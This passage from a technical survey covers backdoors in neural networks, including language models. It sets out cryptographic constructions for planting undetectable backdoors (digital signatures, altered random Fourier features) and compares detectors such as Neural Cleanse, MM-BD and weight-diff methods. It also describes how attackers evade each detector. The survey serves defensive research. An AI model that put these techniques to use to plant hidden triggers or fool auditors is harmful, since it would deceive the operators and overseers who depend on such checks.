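Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for circuits of polynomial size, which can compute essentially anything a computer can compute quickly. The first assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that there is efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that if two circuits of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

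The original circuit is a scrambled pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they create a restricted key that works for every other input and hard-code the wrong answer for the trigger. The defender is given the trigger but cannot tell whether the circuit's answer is wrong, because both possible answers look equally plausible without the full key. The scrambling also hides that the circuit treats this input differently, so no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing.

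This limit therefore applies to input-level detection itself. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallower circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length.

### Models that pass every efficient test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender who has only the model. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier and sells customers a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as changing the last few digits of the loan amount.

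In their definition, the attacker's training procedure produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can reverse the classifier's answer on an input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's classifiers from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. It can be black-box or white-box undetectable, depending on what access the algorithm has to the classifier.

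One construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works for any classifier and is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret signing key can produce but anyone with the matching verification key can check. The attacker modifies the model to check whether one part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Nobody without the signing key can find such an input by querying the model.

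A white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method for training simple classifiers. The classifier's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ at random from a normal distribution and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker draws them so that the product of each *g*ᵢ with a secret key *k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if *g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If *g*ᵢ·*k* is 3.5, adding the key raises the sum to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term changes sign in this way, so the classifier's answer changes.

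To find the backdoor in the weights, an auditor would have to notice that the *g*ᵢ follow this hidden pattern. That means solving continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these lattice problems efficiently, and they base new encryption methods on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron. It relies instead on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

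### Whether stamped inputs stay hidden too

These theorems leave open the possibility of even a perfect input-level detector. Their definition of undetectability assumes an auditor who has the model but no input that carries the trigger, so the auditor would have no triggered input on which to run such a detector.

With the signature construction, a defender who can read the weights can detect every stamped input, because the model contains the verification key and the defender can use it to run the same check. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes this part of the model as easy to find. Even a defender without the weights might notice a stamped input, because altering one bit of the signature makes it invalid and can change the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker could use error-correcting codes to make the backdoor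 tolerate small alterations.

The Fourier construction adds the same key to every input it stamps. Anyone who obtains an input both with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then look for it in later inputs. Without such a pair, detection depends on what clean inputs look like. Stamped inputs are easy to recognize if all clean values are whole numbers and the key adds fractions, but they may not be if the key resembles ordinary variation in the data.

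White-box undetectability rules out any efficient method that finds a trigger in trojaned models but not in honest ones. This is a problem for input-level detectors that start from a recovered trigger, such as the one by Li, Xiang and colleagues.

A defender can also neutralize a trigger without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues average the model's output over many noisy copies of each input, so that similar inputs must get similar outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change.

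### From the theorems to trained networks

The theorem about circuits also applies in principle to neural networks, because a network can compute anything that a Boolean circuit can. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce the scrambled circuit in the proof, but an attacker who supplies a finished model does not have to use ordinary training. The greater obstacle for the attacker is that the original function in the proof is scrambled too, and a customer who ordered a standard image classifier would have reason to suspect a network that contained an obfuscated program. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that current obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use.

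The positive results do not apply directly to real attacks either. In the game, the trigger is a random clean input, but real attackers choose their trigger and usually want it to work on many inputs. Being able to choose the trigger helps the attacker, but reusing it makes detection easier because stamped images then share a pattern that clean images lack. Nobody has shown whether the networks people use belong to an efficiently defendable class.

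The Fourier construction is easy to program. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python libraries and found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests. This is consistent with the theorem, but the failure of a few standard tests to detect the backdoor is much weaker evidence than a proof that no efficient test can succeed.

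Bogdanov and colleagues raise a different objection to this construction. They report that someone without the key can efficiently find more effective changes to the input than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even if it is undetectable.

Their own backdoor does give its owner such an advantage under standard cryptographic assumptions. It works in deep networks, but the first layer must be random and fixed, and it must compress the input. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than chance at telling them apart, and this margin shrinks as the compression increases. Unlike an ordinary trigger, the key makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could cause a false match in a recognition system.

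Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to trained image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They change a few columns of weights in the final layers and hide the changes under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at least 93.5% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that detecting the changes is as hard as sparse PCA, but the proof compares the trojaned model with a version of the original that has noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such a noisy model. The noise itself might therefore make a defender suspicious.

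Choudhary and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the weights. Their trigger is one fixed pattern added to every image, so the proof does not rule out an input-level detector that finds it.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by strengthening a direction the network has already learned for telling two classes apart. Their attack also works on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. For networks trained in the usual way, white-box undetectability without such a noisy reference model remains unproved.

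## Checking inputs compared with checking the model

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection of the weights can find the undetectable backdoors described above. But ordinary backdoors leave traces in a model, and a defender with the weights can look for those traces before the first input arrives. The table compares this kind of check with a filter on inputs.

| | Checking inputs | Checking the model |
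|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this input stamped? | Does this model contain a backdoor? |
| When the defender asks it | for every input, while the model is in use | once before deployment, and again whenever the weights change |
| Access needed | anything from labels alone (SCALE-UP) to weights and activations (IBD-PSC, TED) | usually the weights; some methods also need clean inputs or the model's original version |
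| Cost | from almost nothing to about 100 extra predictions per input | from a millisecond to 17 days per model |
| After an alarm | refuse, review or log one request | reject, replace or repair the model |
| After a miss | one stamped input gets through | the backdoor stays in use |

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern for each class

A trigger is a shortcut from any other class to the target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) looks for such shortcuts by searching, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of every other class to that class. In a trojaned model, the target class should need a much smaller pattern than the rest.

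The method describes a trigger by a pattern of colours Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping an image *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

For each class, an optimization procedure looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

loss(class, *f*(*x*′)) + λ Σ *m*

The first term is small when the model *f* assigns the stamped images to the class, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The procedure adjusts λ so that *f* still assigns more than 99% of the clean images to the class when they are stamped.

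The defender then compares the mask sizes. Suppose a model has seven classes with masks of size 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75 and 80. The median is 70, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 7.4. The smallest mask is 58 below the median, so its anomaly index is 58/7.4, or 7.8. Neural Cleanse treats a class as a backdoor target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

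In the first tests, all six trojaned models had an index above 3, and the six matching clean models had an index below 2. But on a trojaned face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that were not targets. For the four models with a white square as the trigger, the recovered pattern was in the same place as the square and looked roughly like it. For the two models whose triggers the attackers had computed from neurons, the recovered pattern was in a different place from the real trigger and between an eleventh and a sixth of its size.

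The search is slow because it runs once per class. It took 14.6 seconds per class on the face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours in total, and would have taken up to 17 days on two larger models. Stopping the search early, then finishing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others, cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. Gao and colleagues list Neural Cleanse as black-box because it does not read individual neurons, but the search uses gradients, which an ordinary online service does not return.

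Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images from every class, and that most classes are not targets. If many classes are targets, a small mask is no longer unusual. Gao and colleagues write that the reported results suggest the method stops working on one face-recognition task when more than 36.9% of the classes have their own trigger.

### MM-BD: the largest lead for each class

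Neural Cleanse also has to assume how the attacker combines the trigger with the image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoided this by examining only the model's raw class scores, which a final step turns into probabilities. If *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the score of class *i* for input *x*, the maximum margin of class *c* is the largest lead it can have over all other classes on any possible input:

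maxₓ [ *g*_c_(*x*) − max *g*ₖ(*x*) ], where *k* is any class other than *c*

For each class, the detector starts from 30 images of random noise, changes their pixels step by step to increase the class's lead over the other classes, and records the largest lead it reaches. The resulting images don't have to look like anything, and the detector needs no clean images.

The target class should have an unusually large margin because the trigger varies much less than ordinary features. Training images of birds show different species from different angles, while the poisoned images all contain the same pattern. The model overfits to this pattern, which raises the target class's score and lowers the scores of the other classes.

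Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier scores each training image's label at least τ above every other class. On a clean photograph of a cat, "cat" leads the target class by at least τ. When the trigger is added, the target class leads "cat" by at least τ. The trigger therefore shifts the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ. This shift makes a large margin for the target class plausible, but that margin may not be the largest, because other classes could also have large margins on unnatural inputs.

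To decide whether the largest margin is an outlier, the detector fits a probability distribution to the margins of the other classes. If *H* is the share of this distribution below the largest margin and *K* is the number of classes, the *p*-value is

*p* = 1 − *H*^(*K* − 1)

The exponent is needed because the largest of several values tends to be high anyway. With ten classes, *H* = 0.98 gives a *p*-value of 0.17, while *H* = 0.999 gives 0.009. The detector reports a backdoor if the *p*-value is below 0.05.

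The next table gives the share of trojaned CIFAR-10 models in which each method found the backdoor and correctly identified its target class. Each figure comes from 30 models. The trigger worked either on images from one source class or on images from all classes except the target.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, one source class | Neural Cleanse, all classes | MM-BD, one source class | MM-BD, all classes |
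|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 67% | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Single changed pixel | 57% | 37% | 83% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 93% | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| One-colour patch | 90% | 77% | 77% | 100% |
| Blended noise patch | 37% | 33% | 87% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 43% of clean models and MM-BD flagged 13%, although MM-BD's threshold should in theory give a 5% false-alarm rate. With ten classes, MM-BD has only nine margins to estimate what is normal from. Lowering the *p*-value threshold to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced detection from 91% to 82%. Severe class imbalance can also produce false alarms.

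MM-BD took 37 seconds to check a traffic-sign model, compared with 412 seconds for Neural Cleanse. STRIP adds about 6 milliseconds per traffic sign, so checking about 6,000 images takes as long as MM-BD's check of the model. This comparison is rough because the research groups used different graphics cards and networks, but it shows why checking the model can take less time than checking every input in a busy service.

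MM-BD also detected all ten WaNet models and eight of ten models with sample-specific triggers. It did less well on weak backdoors, detecting six of ten models when a label-consistent attack succeeded only 65% of the time.

The standard test fails if every class is a target, because no ordinary margins are left for comparison. An attacker can also train a model to have a smaller margin for the target class and larger margins for the others. One such model passed as clean with a *p*-value of 0.34, although the attack succeeded 96% of the time. Its accuracy on clean images was about 89%, slightly below the usual 91%. The attack's nearly 11 hours of extra training, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues emphasize, are a small obstacle for a determined attacker.

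### Reading a backdoor from the weights

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD both run the model many times. Some newer methods only read its weights. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined just the final layer of image classifiers, which computes the score of class *i* as

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*f*(*x*) + *b*ᵢ

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations from the previous layer, *w*ᵢ is the class's list of weights and *b*ᵢ is a constant. Training on stamped images must raise the target class's score whenever the trigger appears, by changing the weights or the constant. In some trojaned models the target class had the highest average weight. In others its average looked normal, but its constant was the highest or its weights were unusually spread out.

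Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of how unusual each class's numbers are. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 trojaned models, it detected 97.2% of them and wrongly flagged 1.0% of clean models. It scanned each model in about a millisecond without a graphics card. The researchers chose the combination by testing which measures worked in different settings, so an attack unlike those in the benchmark could be harder to detect.

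The speed of a check matters because attackers can change a model after its first inspection. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that inserts a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73 milliseconds. An operator could repeat a one-millisecond check throughout the day, but not one that takes hours.

A language model's weights may even reveal the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, assumes that the defender has a suspicious fine-tuned model and its trusted base model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspicious model's to get the changes made by fine-tuning, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.

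This measurement alone is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value *v* with its values in a few clean fine-tuned models:

score = (*v* − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose a common token has a value of 9 in the suspicious model and an average of 8.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its score is 0.5. A rarer token with a value of 5, an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 10, so it ranks much higher.

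The method ranks tokens as trigger candidates without running the suspicious model. Its top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

Two attacks defeated the method. In one, the attacker did not train the early layers on the poisoned data and instead added random changes of a normal size to their weights. In the other, the attacker added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty. The method found none of the triggers in eight models of each kind, and the backdoors worked every time. Khilar also tried to remove the backdoor by restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

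Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked mainly for the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. Their best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's weights, then estimates how each direction affects the model's output and uses that estimate to produce a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. On backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, a word describing the behaviour was among the top ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

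That result measures how well the lists describe a known backdoor, but a real auditor doesn't know which word is the trigger and has to recognize it among unrelated ones. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these models, so a word may rank high only because it was in the fine-tuning data.

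They also compared the models' activations and output probabilities on ordinary text. Attackers could defeat both comparisons by training the model to behave like its base model whenever the trigger was absent. This training hardly affected the best weight-based method. Rearranging the network's hidden units defeated the weight-based methods but not the activation and output comparisons.

### What a filter leaves undone

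Hou and colleagues warn that IBD-PSC can only filter out images stamped with the trigger. It cannot repair the model, recover the trigger or determine an image's true class. They advise people to use only trusted models and training resources.

Checking inputs can protect a backdoored model while it is in use. If a filter catches 95% of inputs that carry the trigger, an attacker's first attempt fails 19 times out of 20, even though the backdoor is still there. This greatly reduces the risk for an operator who cannot replace the model.

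Filtering inputs does not change the model's weights. Anyone who runs a copy of the model without the filter, for example on a phone or in another company's product, is fully exposed to the backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes the model for a new task may also pass the backdoor on.

The defender also usually learns nothing about the backdoor until a stamped input arrives, and an attacker may wait for years. Gao and colleagues found one exception when they trained a model to give varied predictions for blended stamped images so that STRIP would not detect them. Clean images then had an average entropy above 3 bits, instead of the usual 1 or so. A defender could have noticed this while setting the threshold, before any attack.

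Finally, every stamped input that the filter misses reaches a model that still responds to the trigger. If the miss rate is *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a detector misses 5% of inputs stamped with the trigger, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 51% chance of getting at least one past it in 14 attempts. With a miss rate of 1%, it takes 69 attempts to reach 50%. An attacker who built the model may need far fewer, because they can run the same detector on their own copy and send only the stamped inputs that passed there.

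If the defender blocks a sender after the first alarm, an attacker with one account has only a 5% chance of success, because the first failure ends the attack. They need 14 accounts to get back to 51%. But with an FPR of 1%, an honest user who sends 100 clean requests has a 63% chance of being blocked. Blocking after several alarms, or after a reviewer has confirmed one, would be more practical.

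### What a flagged input reveals about the model

Gao and colleagues argue that an input flagged by STRIP also answers the question about the model, which is then very probably trojaned.

A single alarm is weak evidence that a model is trojaned. Suppose one model in 100 is trojaned, one in 1,000 inputs to a trojaned model carries the trigger, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A random input then sets off the alarm 1% of the time with a clean model and 1.09% of the time with a trojaned one. By Bayes' theorem, one alarm raises the probability that the model is trojaned from 1% to about 1.1%.

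The flagged input itself can provide better evidence. If its label is plainly wrong, and the model assigns the same label to other images when SentiNet pastes the suspicious region onto them, the model has a serious weakness, though not necessarily a backdoor.

### Repairing a model with the inputs it receives

Flagged inputs can also help remove the backdoor. Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, repaired image classifiers using a batch of 100 unlabelled test images, ten of which carried the trigger. The defender needs white-box access but no clean reference set.

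The method first looks for the stamped images. For each image, it switches off neurons that respond strongly to that image and contribute little to the model's performance on the batch, then counts how many of the 100 predictions change. If the image is stamped, these neurons tend to include those that carry the backdoor, so the predictions for other stamped images change too. The method treats the six images with the highest counts as stamped.

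It then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the attack, using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The neurons join the network one at a time in random order. If *V*(*S*) is the attack's success with the set of neurons *S*, the Shapley value of neuron *i* is its average contribution when it joins:

φᵢ = average of [ *V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*) ]

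For example, suppose a backdoor uses two neurons. The attack succeeds 20% of the time with only the first, 60% with only the second and 100% with both. The first neuron raises the success rate by 20 points if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 30. The second neuron's value is 70. Guan and colleagues used only 40 random orders and stopped each one early when the remaining neurons no longer mattered.

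They calculated a similar value for ordinary accuracy and permanently removed neurons that mattered a lot for the attack but little for accuracy. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 88.2% to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 2.1%, and accuracy from 54.3% to 50.1%.

The repair depends on finding the stamped images. When Guan and colleagues chose images at random, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time on CIFAR-10. The same happened when they used TeCo to find stamped images on a VGG19 network, where its AUROC was about 0.5. With their own detector, the attack's success rate on that network fell to 2.6%.

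A batch in which one image in ten is stamped is unlikely in practice. In a harder test, only 1% of the images were stamped and some batches contained none. The researchers combined 20 batches and used TeCo with their own detector. This reduced the attack success rate to 5.7%, but accuracy also fell, to 84.5%. An attacker who uses the trigger only once would give the defender much less evidence. The standard version always selects six images, so the defender needs another reason to believe that any of them are stamped.

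This repair removes the backdoor only after several attacks have arrived, and some of them may already have succeeded. But it uses a filter's alarms to make a lasting change to the model, which the filter alone cannot do.

### When the defender cannot inspect the model

A customer of an online service usually has neither the model's weights nor the right to change them. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to defend the model at test time. Its method treats every image and tries to recover the true label, so the limitation that Hou and colleagues describe does not apply to every test-time defence. *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) also proposes cleaning inputs, because existing defences for such services need training samples or white-box access.

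For language models, Mo, Xu and colleagues add clean worked examples of the task to the user's prompt (*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*). The customer can do this without access to the model's weights.

Some model-level checks are possible with black-box access. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention BAIT, which tries to recover a language model's hidden output without knowing the trigger. But a customer who finds a backdoor this way cannot repair the model and can only change provider or protect their own requests. Model-level checks also do not help against attacks placed in the prompt, such as those STAR was built for.

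### Using both kinds of check

A defender who has the model's weights can inspect the model before deployment and filter its inputs afterwards. If the inspection finds a backdoor, the simplest response is to use another model. If no other model is available, a filter can protect the system while the defender repairs the model.

Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed this use of a filter in *Neural Cleanse*. The recovered pattern shows which neurons the backdoor uses, and the filter rejects inputs that activate them strongly. In their traffic-sign model, these neurons had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered pattern and 304 with the real trigger.

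The repair may need only a few clean images. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues capped each neuron's activation, using 20 clean images per class to keep ordinary predictions unchanged. This lowered the success rate of a BadNets attack from 99.9% to 1.8% and accuracy by one percentage point. It barely affected the faint chessboard trigger, which raises activations only slightly, so a defender should keep the filter running after the repair.

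A filter is also useful when the inspection finds nothing. If a model-level check detects 91% of trojaned models and the filter catches 95% of stamped inputs, only about 0.5% of stamped inputs get past both, assuming the two methods fail independently. But their failures are often related. Gao and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse, SentiNet and STRIP all have trouble with source-specific triggers, so these triggers would still be hard to detect with all three combined.

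STRIP and MM-BD each cover some of the other's failures. STRIP fails on WaNet and source-specific triggers, while MM-BD found all the WaNet models and most backdoors with a single source class. MM-BD's standard test fails when every class is a target, but STRIP can still work because it judges each input separately. Gao and colleagues put ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 model, each targeting a different class, and STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the images carrying each trigger, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Neither group tested the two detectors together, and an attacker who knows about both could train a model to evade them.
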